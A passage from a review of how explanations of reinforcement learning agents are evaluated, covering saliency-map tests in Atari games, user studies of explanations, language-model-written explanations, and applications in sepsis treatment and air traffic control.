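Researchers can avoid unrealistic images by changing the game's state and using the game itself to render the new frame. Atrey and colleagues first checked how often researchers tested the conclusions they drew from saliency maps, then used this approach to test such conclusions.

In a survey of 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three had further experimental support. One came from Rupprecht and colleagues, who suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. They watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. The other two came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents were memorising. They added a pellet beside Ms. Pac-Man's usual path and rearranged the ships in Space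 Invaders, and both agents behaved as before.

The sample is uneven, since 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues. But counting by paper gives a similar result, as only 2 of the 11 papers tested any of their claims. The count may also be slightly strict, because it lists Mott and colleagues' claim about attention in Seaquest as untested even though they ran an experiment with a pasted fish.

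Many of the claims could not have been tested as they stood. One was that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would prove this wrong. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a standard form for claims:

*A set of objects is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.*

For Breakout, the claim is that salient bricks show the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. The next step is to change the game while preserving this idea, for example by moving the tunnel sideways, and check whether the saliency follows the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set every object's position. They tested three claims about agents trained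 with A2C, using gradient, blur and object saliency maps.

In Breakout, once the ball has opened a tunnel through the bricks, the tunnel is often bright on the saliency map, and many people have concluded that agents aim for it. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole pattern of bricks and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the left, but this did not restore the original saliency pattern. The saliency evidently depended on location as well as on the tunnel itself.

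This refutes the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are. But the researchers measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that had learned to aim only at tunnels on the right might produce similar saliency maps, and those maps would accurately reflect what it uses.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The agent may have used the score to keep track of its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero from time to time, changed it to random numbers, held it constant, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same.

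The researchers then compared the changes in reward with the changes in object saliency and found correlations of only 0.041 to 0.274. The paper calls all but one of these statistically insignificant, but according to its appendix, only the weakest, for the fixed score, is insignificant. The paper's conclusion still holds, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Part of that correlation may also be an artefact, because when an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which could link low saliency with lost reward.

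However, the experiment partly supports the maps. They marked the score as important, and the agent did play worse when the score was wrong. But the maps did not show how the agent used the score, or how much a particular change would harm its play.

In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. Over 1,000 frames, the saliency of one of the five enemies in the object maps rose somewhat as it came closer, with a correlation of −0.275 between saliency and distance. The relationship was negligible for the other four. (The paper gives −0.298 for one of them, but its p-value fits −0.030, so this is probably a misprint.) When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

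The blur maps support the original impression slightly more. All five enemies were somewhat more salient when close, with correlations between distance and salience from −0.19 to −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, only one of them still showed a significant effect, which was small.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an "exploratory tool" and not an explanatory one, so any hypothesis drawn from them needs other evidence. Their own method requires a game whose state researchers can control, and they warn that it would not work well for repeated changes to agents with memory.

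### Faithful maps and mistaken readings

A claim based on a relevance map can be wrong even if the map is right. For example, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents trained to play Pong whose maps highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. These are the game's three moving objects, so the agents seemed to rely on the right objects.

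The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it continued to play, and the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 0.99. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent instead of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues noticed this in a more transparent agent, whose decision tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they removed the opponent from that agent's inputs and retrained it, it learned to play with or without a visible opponent.

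Delfosse and colleagues say these results call the faithfulness of the maps into question. That seems too harsh, since the maps highlighted the opponent and the agents did depend on it. The mistake was to assume that an agent looks at the opponent for the same reason a person would. The researchers' other criticism, that the maps are too coarse, is fairer, because no heat map can show that an agent is using one object as a stand-in for another.

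An invisible opponent is also unfamiliar to the agent, which may explain part of the drop in scores. Delfosse and colleagues partly addressed this with another version of the game, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They report that results from this version also cast doubt on the maps.

Beylier and colleagues have since answered some of Atrey and colleagues' criticisms by checking saliency against behaviour. Besides their experiment with recoloured bricks, they built two versions of Pong with a second ball, and the agent earned a reward for returning that ball in only one of them. They then gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly chose the ball that had received more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents that had never earned a reward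 for the second ball still sometimes went for it, and it was somewhat salient in their maps.

In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated human arm and press the button matching a colour on a screen. Relevance scores were higher for the agents' sense of the arm's position than for their vision, and the researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. They then trained new agents with buttons that moved, and the scores for the sight of the buttons were significantly higher. This fits their suspicion, but the new agents had also learned a harder task. Moving the buttons while the original agents performed the task would test the suspicion more directly.

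## Tests of whether explanations help people

A saliency map can be faithful to an agent's network but useless to the person looking at it. Insertion tests and sanity checks can't detect this because they don't involve people.

### What to measure, and with whom

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, people use the explanation in the real task, as when a doctor uses relevance scores to check an insulin dose. At the middle level, people do a simplified task, such as predicting the next move in a video game, which costs less and doesn't require doctors. At the lowest level, researchers calculate a substitute measure, such as the result of an insertion test, without involving people. Most experiments with people and agents are at the middle level, so how well their results apply to real tasks depends on how closely the simplified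 task resembles the real one.

Researchers can also either ask people what they think of an explanation or measure what they can do with it. According to Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, studies of agents usually ask for ratings of qualities such as clarity or confidence. They object that ratings reveal only opinions, and that these may depend on who the participants are and how the questions are worded. They want researchers to measure *actionability* as well, meaning an explanation's ability to change what people do. Their suggestions include these tasks:

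| Task | What participants do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict what the agent will do next | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term behaviour |
| Goal | Choose the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Predict the agent's next intermediate goal | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
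| Counterfactual | Find a change to the state that would change the action | The smallest such change takes a lot of computing to find |
| Shared task | Complete a task with the agent's help | People may succeed without using the explanation |

An explanation can't be tested with a question it already answers. A counterfactual explanation, for example, already shows a change that would alter the action. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing or using common sense. They still consider ratings useful, partly because comparing people's confidence with their accuracy can show whether an explanation misleads them.

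### Finding a planted fault

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their blur maps could expose an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame, which marked the action a strong expert agent was most likely to take. A new agent learned to predict the expert's choices from these frames, so it could read the hints. A control agent was trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to rely on the game itself. After 3 million frames, both kinds of agent scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

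They then showed 31 students videos of both agents playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 35.5% of the students thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 48.4% chose the agent that read the hints. With the maps, 58.1% chose the control agent and 25.8% the other. Each time, 16.1% couldn't tell.

All the students saw the maps second, so some may have changed their answers because they had watched the agents for longer. But their other answers suggest the maps did help. When asked what the overfit agent mainly relied on, 67.7% said the ball before seeing the maps, and the same share said the hint pixels afterwards.

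This fault was easy to see, however, because the hint pixels had nothing to do with the game, so anyone who saw them highlighted had reason to be suspicious. A map that highlights the opponent's paddle in Pong wouldn't arouse the same suspicion, although the agents studied by Delfosse and colleagues relied on that paddle too heavily.

### Solving chess puzzles and predicting moves

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, about the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came with a saliency map from one of three methods or with no map.

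| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blur method's formulas | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Object masking | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA's maps helped the players, while maps from the two older methods seem to have hindered them. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps based on the blur method's formulas often confused players by highlighting pieces irrelevant to the tactic.

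The paper's text describes the object-masking maps as "marginally better" than no map, but in the table, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map. Either the text or the table must be wrong. The introduction also claims that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and reduced the time by 31% compared with existing methods, but neither number follows from the table. SARFA's advantage of almost 16 percentage points over no map doesn't depend on the object-masking result, but the table gives no margins of error.

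The puzzles test whether a map helps people find a good move, which people can do without understanding the chess engine. A map that explains the engine's winning move highlights the pieces involved in the solution, so it works as a hint.

In a test that came closer to measuring understanding, Iyer and colleagues showed 40 participants short clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to predict its next move. Half of the participants also saw the last three frames as screenshots, and the other half saw them as object saliency maps. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

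The maps did help in some situations. In one, a cherry lay to the left and pellets lay below. In the screenshot group, 75% expected the agent to go left for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would keep going down. In another situation, the screenshot group did better. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the maps replaced the screenshots instead of adding to them, so the map group had less information about the walls and about what each object was.

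In a separate task, the same participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just seen. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so people may need practice to read such maps.

### Describing an agent's strategy

People can predict an agent's move without a good idea of how it works in general, so *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) measured both prediction and general understanding. The study used a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four areas each turn. None of the 124 participants had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. One group saw only the game, while the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars (the charts used in reward decomposition), or both.

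At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the attack and then saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

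The two kinds of explanation helped people notice different things. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, discovered that the agent's value estimates included large penalties for harming its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. The estimates were wrong because the agent had learned them while exploring, when it sometimes attacked friendly units at random. Another 15 participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and 10 of them had seen saliency maps.

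The explanations did not make people consistently better at predicting attacks. At three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most. One participant complained that the maps and bars made it confusing to work out the main factor. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, so that they don't distract people who don't need them.

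Any study of single decisions must also choose which decisions to show. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested how much this choice matters. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for the normal game score, one only for eating power pills, and one with an added penalty for being caught by a ghost. Their 133 participants watched short video summaries of the agents, made up of either random clips or clips chosen by the version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar clips. For half of the participants, the videos included saliency maps made by relevance propagation.

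Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and gained or lost points for their picks. They also chose which agent in each pair they thought was the better player.

| Task | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Chosen clips | Chosen clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking important objects (average score) | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Choosing the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

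Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved the results in three of the four comparisons, while adding the maps made no significant difference in any. With random clips, the maps may have made it harder to pick the important objects. The paper gives a p-value of 0.965 for that comparison, which suggests a one-sided test that could only detect an improvement. If so, the fall from 1.50 to 0.73 is close to significant in the other direction.

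The most encouraging result for the maps came from people's written descriptions of the agents' strategies. Among people who saw the chosen clips, these descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). People who saw maps more often noticed that the agents relied mainly on the area around Ms. Pac-Man.

Huber and colleagues give several reasons why the maps helped so little. Participants mentioned the highlighting in fewer than a third of their justifications, and some found it hard to follow in a moving video. Widely spread attention meant that an agent had not yet learned which information mattered, but some people in pilot studies took it as a sign of a good agent, because the agent seemed to be considering more information. The maps also changed little with the action being explained, so they could hardly show why the agent chose one action over another.

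Participants with training in AI chose the better agent more often with saliency maps than without. This fits the view that such maps are better suited to developers, but each group had only four or five of these participants.

### Recognising an agent's goal

A developer who finds an agent behaving strangely may need to know what it has learned to pursue, which may not be what the designer intended. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations reveal this. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

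- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each pill, and for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
- **Survive:** half a point for each step alive.
- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for each step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The 100 participants, recruited online, saw a game state with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose its goal from the four. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, so every method received 400 answers:

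- A video showed what the agent did after a similar moment in its training.
- A reward forecast described, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps.
- A sentence described the agent's next action.
- A SARFA saliency map highlighted what most influenced that action.

Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The table also shows how often participants said they were confident or very confident, how often they were right when they said so, and how well they thought they had understood the explanation, rated from 1 to 5.

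| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video clearly beat guessing for all four goals. The reward forecast was little better than guessing for three of them. It did well only for the agent that tried to lose a life, with 50.5% correct. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people only had to notice the minus sign.

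With SARFA, people did almost exactly as well as they would have by guessing. Of every 100 people, 5 got at least three of the four questions right and 67 got at least one right, compared with about 5 and 68 for guessing. But the wrong answers weren't evenly spread, and for every goal the most common answer was wrong. For example, people most often thought the agent trying to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks consider different features important for the same goal, so a map can consistently point people to the wrong goal.

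People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, although with the video, confident answers were right more often than unconfident ones. With the description of the next action, people were confident in more than half of their answers, but these confident answers were hardly better than guesses. The "very confident" ones were correct only 20.8% of the time.

The ratings were just as misleading, and relying on them alone would have ranked the methods in the wrong order. People felt they understood the next-action description almost as well as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They gave the reward forecast the lowest rating, yet it came second in accuracy. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies with similar tasks also found poor performance despite high confidence.

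There are some reasons for caution about the ranking. Towers had helped develop both of the top-ranked methods. Unlike the other explanations, the video showed the agent acting over more than one step, and people may be able to recognise a goal from any clip of the agent playing. No group saw ordinary clips, so it is unclear whether choosing a similar moment from training helped. The closest thing to a group without an explanation was the next-action description, which reveals nothing about the agent's reasons. Towers and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey had no attention checks after the introduction, that some participants found the instructions confusing, and that the agents sometimes played badly for their own goals.

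### Why SARFA helped in chess but not in Ms. Pac-Man

SARFA raised the share of chess puzzles that people solved by 16 percentage points, but participants who saw its maps in Ms. Pac-Man did no better than chance. These results are compatible because the tasks were different. A chess player already knows the goal and the rules and only has to find the move, so a map that highlights the pieces involved in the best move reduces the number of moves to consider. In Ms. Pac-Man, participants had to work out the agent's goal, which a map may not reveal because agents with opposite goals can rely on the same features.

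For example, suppose a ghost is to the right of Ms. Pac-Man, who can go left or right. An agent that tries to survive gives left a Q-value of 2 and right a Q-value of 0, so it goes left. Without the ghost, both would be 2. An agent that tries to lose a life gives left a Q-value of −2 and right a Q-value of 0, so it goes right, towards the ghost. Without the ghost, both would be −2. In each case, removing the ghost lowers the chosen action's share from 0.88 to 0.5, and SARFA gives the ghost a score of 0.55. The two maps would look the same, even though one agent is fleeing the ghost and the other is running into it.

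Knowing the direction of the move would distinguish these two agents, but not an agent fleeing left from one going left to eat dots. This may be why the next-action description did little better than the maps. A longer video can distinguish the latter pair, because only the agent that is after dots will keep collecting them once the ghost has gone.

Puri and colleagues tested skilled chess players, whereas Towers and colleagues recruited members of the public, many of whom had probably never seen a saliency map. Better training for participants might therefore improve the Ms. Pac-Man results somewhat, but it couldn't help them tell identical maps apart.

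### Putting the scores into words

Language models can now explain an agent's decisions in sentences, which many people find easier to read than a list of scores. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes several approaches. Zhang and colleagues imitated the agent's policy with a decision tree, then gave a language model the part of the tree that applied to the current decision. Users could ask follow-up questions, including what the agent would have done in a different situation. Lu and colleagues gave language models only records of an agent's behaviour, and found that the models struggled to work out how the agent made decisions.

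Belouadah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg tested whether language models can turn relevance scores into correct sentences. They trained agents on the cart-pole task and on Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. They then asked each language model to explain an agent's action, given the state, the action, the features' scores from integrated gradients, and a description of how the task works.

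The researchers rated each explanation from 0 to 2 on two measures. *Soundness* is whether the explanation is logically correct and shows how the action helps the agent reach its goal. A typical unsound explanation is that the lander fired its left engine to correct a tilt to the right, when that engine corrects a tilt to the left. *Fidelity* is whether the explanation includes the features with the highest scores.

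The researchers compared three ways of producing the text. In the simplest, the model reasons step by step and answers once. In the second, a search procedure has the model criticise, rewrite and score its explanation several times. In the third, the researchers first fine-tune the model on 500 checked examples for each task. The table gives the average soundness for Lunar Lander; the fidelity scores were similar.

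| Language model | One answer | With search | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The search helped the larger models most, and fine-tuning helped the small ones most. o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which were trained to reason before answering, made almost no mistakes even without help. Much stronger models have appeared since, so writing a logically correct sentence about a simple task is probably no longer the main difficulty.

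The two measures' omissions are a bigger problem. Fidelity here means that the sentence agrees with the relevance scores, so a sentence that repeats misleading scores from integrated gradients still gets full marks. The soundness measure also assumes that the action was sensible. The prompts ask how the action helps the agent land safely, and they tell the model that criticises the explanations not to criticise the action itself. If the agent has made a mistake, such a prompt encourages the model to invent a good reason for it, whereas a developer looking for faults needs an explanation that exposes the mistake.

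Belouadah and colleagues also tried using three language models as judges, with a majority vote. The judges agreed with the human experts on 76% of the soundness ratings and 72% of the fidelity ratings. They did worst on partly sound explanations, rating 1 of 12 correctly. Some mistakes came from reading too literally, such as treating "assists rightward movement" as contradicting "increases rightward movement". The judges also tended to give full marks to fluent explanations that were partly vague.

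This comparison involved no users, so it belongs to the lowest of the three levels. It shows that language models can describe relevance scores correctly, but not that the descriptions help anyone. The survey by Towers and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do. Its plainest explanation, a sentence about the next action, scored well on understanding but hardly improved people's answers.

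*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) does involve users, although it concerns automated planning, not reinforcement learning. Its 131 participants tried to find good plans with the help of explanations. 66 of them received explanations from a language model, and the other 65 received explanations from fixed templates. Their bonus depended on the quality of their best plan, so the study measured their performance as well as their opinions. However, the researchers kept only people who had finished the study, tried at least two plans and used the explanations at least once. If one kind of explanation made more people give up, the two remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

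### Recent studies with users

Some other recent studies also combine ratings with a task. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), each participant used both a new method and an older one to answer questions about what a team of agents would do. The researchers counted correct predictions separately for each type of question. Participants rated the new explanations higher on every quality measured, even though these were more complex.

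*ReShap* asks people to read its simplified policy and work out which action the agent would take in a given Atari state. This is a good test of whether people can follow the policy. In a second task, participants watch clips of the original and simplified agents and rate how much they trust each one's decisions. The paper calls this trust calibration, but a rating alone can't show whether the trust is warranted.

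Other work still relies mainly on people's opinions. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) use a graph to explain agents in a strategy game. The graph shows how quantities such as the numbers of workers and barracks affect one another. They tested the graph's fidelity without people, then asked experts for their opinions of the method in an exploratory study. The experts found it useful for examining high-level strategies, but this doesn't show that they understood the strategies correctly.

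*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) comes closer to a real task, in which 12 participants taught a real robot arm by demonstrating movements. In one condition, the robot's explanation named a feature that its reward did not yet capture properly, such as a person or a laptop near the arm. The study compares this condition with alternatives to test whether the explanation leads people to give more informative demonstrations, which is a direct measure of actionability. With so few participants, the study might detect only fairly large effects.

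## Explanations in medicine, power grids, air traffic and other critical settings

Researchers have developed and tested most explanations of agents on games, where a mistake loses a few points. Explanations matter more where errors can cause serious or irreversible harm, where a person must approve the agent's action or be ready to override it, and where someone is accountable for the result. Intensive care, air traffic control and emergency power grid control all meet these conditions.

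The people involved need explanations at different times, from an air traffic controller who may have seconds to judge an agent's suggestion to an accident investigator who may have months. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) note in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* that EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, distinguishes explanations for developers, for operational users, and for those who govern and maintain a system.

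### Sepsis: from a blood test to a doctor's decision

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the falling blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill the patient, and doctors often disagree about the right dose.

The best-known agent for this task is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt it from the records of 18,143 patients and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. One of their four cases was a 63-year-old woman with low blood pressure who had already received both treatments. Her data became a recommendation and a chart in four steps:

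1. The program collected her vital signs, laboratory results and treatments for a four-hour period.
2. It assigned her to the most similar of 750 patient states.
3. It looked up the estimated value of the treatments in that state. There are 25 options, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The best one for her meant more fluid and no change in vasopressors.
4. A separate classifier, trained to recognise patients in that state, provided SHAP scores. A chart showed the five features that contributed most to placing her there, and how far each was from the average.

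One clinician's comment, apparently about this patient, shows how such a chart can mislead. The clinician could not see why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, would be a reason to start fluids instead of vasopressors, and rejected the advice. A high level can be a sign of dehydration, so a low one does look like a poor reason to give fluids. But the scores explained only why the program had put the patient in a particular group. The program based its recommendation on how patients in that group had fared after each treatment, which the chart did not show.

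Nobody knows which treatment was right. Most of the senior doctors who saw this case without AI advice also chose more fluid, but the doctor who treated the woman increased the vasopressor instead.

Across all the cases, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart than as text alone. Explanations hardly changed their decisions, though. Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. Half of them "negotiated", for example by accepting the fluids but postponing the vasopressor. Eleven said they would want bedside information that the agent could not observe, such as whether raising the patient's legs improved the circulation.

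In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) recorded the exact doses that 86 intensive-care doctors chose for written cases. Advice from the AI Clinician alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour, and advice with a list of important features shifted them by an average of 85 ml per hour. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same with and without the list. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice.

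These averages don't prove that the explanations had no effect. An explanation that led doctors to accept good advice and reject bad advice might leave the average shift unchanged. The way the researchers ranked the features may also help explain the result. They listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the average for the assigned state. The invented example below shows the problem, with values in standard deviations from the average of all patients. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

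| Feature | Patient | Average in state A | Average in state B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Lactate | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Age | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The squared distance from the patient to state A is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.20, and to state B it is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.65, so the program chooses A. If A calls for vasopressors and B for fluids, blood pressure alone determines the treatment, because age fits both states equally and lactate slightly favours B. Yet the ranking puts age first and blood pressure last. This may be one reason several doctors in the study commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

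The strongest argument for showing explanations at the bedside is that they could help doctors notice dangerous advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 19 doctors, a mannequin and a fictional AI that gave safe or unsafe advice. A screen showed the advice with four explanations, including feature importance. The doctors looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, compared with 704), but nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation received about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. The doctors' final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe advice than from the safe advice, so they seem to have rejected much of the unsafe advice without relying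 on the explanations.

A larger study suggests that even poor advice can make doctors reconsider. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US physicians six complex cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, although following every recommendation would have given only 31.8%. With less prescriptive advice, meant to leave doctors more room for their own reasoning, the figure was 42.9%.

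All of these doctors were treating simulated or past patients, so these experiments do not show whether the AI Clinician's explanations improve anyone's care. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues mentioned an ongoing evaluation of the system with new patients.

### A sepsis policy with a perfect score

Relevance scores have been more informative for people checking a policy before use. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) studied a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records, with 716 patient states that each have fixed values for 47 features. The benchmark gives the probability of every transition between states, so a program can calculate a policy's survival rate exactly. The best possible policy saves 87.51% of patients and the worst saves 63.3%.

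Gross trained a neural network to copy an optimal policy and then improved it by reinforcement learning, while a "shield" replaced any suboptimal action. The network reached 87.51% survival. Gross then cut the network's connections to one feature at a time and recalculated survival. Survival fell most when the network was cut off from the feature recording how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Shuffling each feature's values between states gave a similar result, and the previous dose was the most important feature in 93.4% of states.

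Gross concludes that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. It could then fail wherever past doses and present condition are not related as they are in the benchmark. Alternatively, the network may use the previous dose to identify the state. There are only 716 different inputs, so one distinctive number can narrow down the state considerably, and the network may have memorised the best treatment for each. Checking whether the recommended dose rises with the previous one would help to distinguish these explanations. In either case, the network might do badly with real patients, and this risk was not apparent from the survival figure. Gross suggests retraining the network to rely less on this feature, but did not try it, and no clinicians took part.

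Two other sepsis studies produce scores that are harder to interpret. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to imitate a policy and then measures which features the forests need. Its scores therefore describe the policy only as well as the forests imitate it. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) shows attention weights for vital signs over time, along with written reasons such as low blood pressure and high lactate. A doctor would find these reasons sensible, but that is evidence only that they are plausible.

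### Air traffic control

Mehmeti and colleagues trained an agent to guide one simulated aircraft from the top of a 40-by-40-mile grid to the bottom. A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 nautical miles lies in the middle. At each step, the agent turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keeps its heading. For each step of a flight, the researchers computed the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

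The zone's coordinates scored highest when the aircraft passed near the zone, and the distance to the target scored highest at the end. Mehmeti and colleagues read this as a shift of attention from safety to the goal. The scores can't support that reading, because the zone is always in the same place, and an input that never changes has the same effect as a constant inside the network. For example, a neuron that computes 0.1 × 20 + 1 and one that computes 0 × 20 + 3 both give 3 whenever the coordinate is 20. Networks that differ only in this way produce identical routes, yet the coordinate has a gradient only in the first. The coordinate's score can still rise near the zone, because the output is more sensitive to that neuron in some states than in others.

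The distance to the target has a similar problem. The target is also fixed, so the aircraft's position determines the distance, but the gradient measures the effect of changing one without the other, which is impossible. Moving the no-fly zone during training and testing would make the zone's scores meaningful. Mehmeti and colleagues call their work preliminary and plan to add counterfactuals and reward decomposition. They did not test the charts with controllers.

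Air traffic controllers took part in Project Bluebird, a collaboration between the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud as they watched two agents manage simulated traffic. Neither agent uses reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon searches for the best combination of plans. When an aircraft was selected, the display highlighted the "relevant aircraft", meaning the other traffic that limited what the selected aircraft could safely do.

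This display helped the controllers find faults. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers pointed out that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". Controllers already think in terms of relevant traffic, so they could compare the agent's selection with their own. They could not easily do that with a gradient for the x coordinate of a no-fly zone. The display comes directly from the agents' rules and calculations. For a neural network, researchers would need a relevance method to produce it, and as with any such method, the result might not accurately reflect what the network computes.

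Falcon also displayed its plans for all the aircraft involved, which the controllers found useful but a lot to take in. Seeing how the agents worked did not always increase the controllers' trust, which was reasonable because they often judged the work to be below professional standards. One controller described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeated the same mistake.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) concerns a simulation of UK airspace for testing agents. It requires the agents to explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity, and in no more detail than an assessor can use in real time.

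### Power grids, traffic signals and telephone networks

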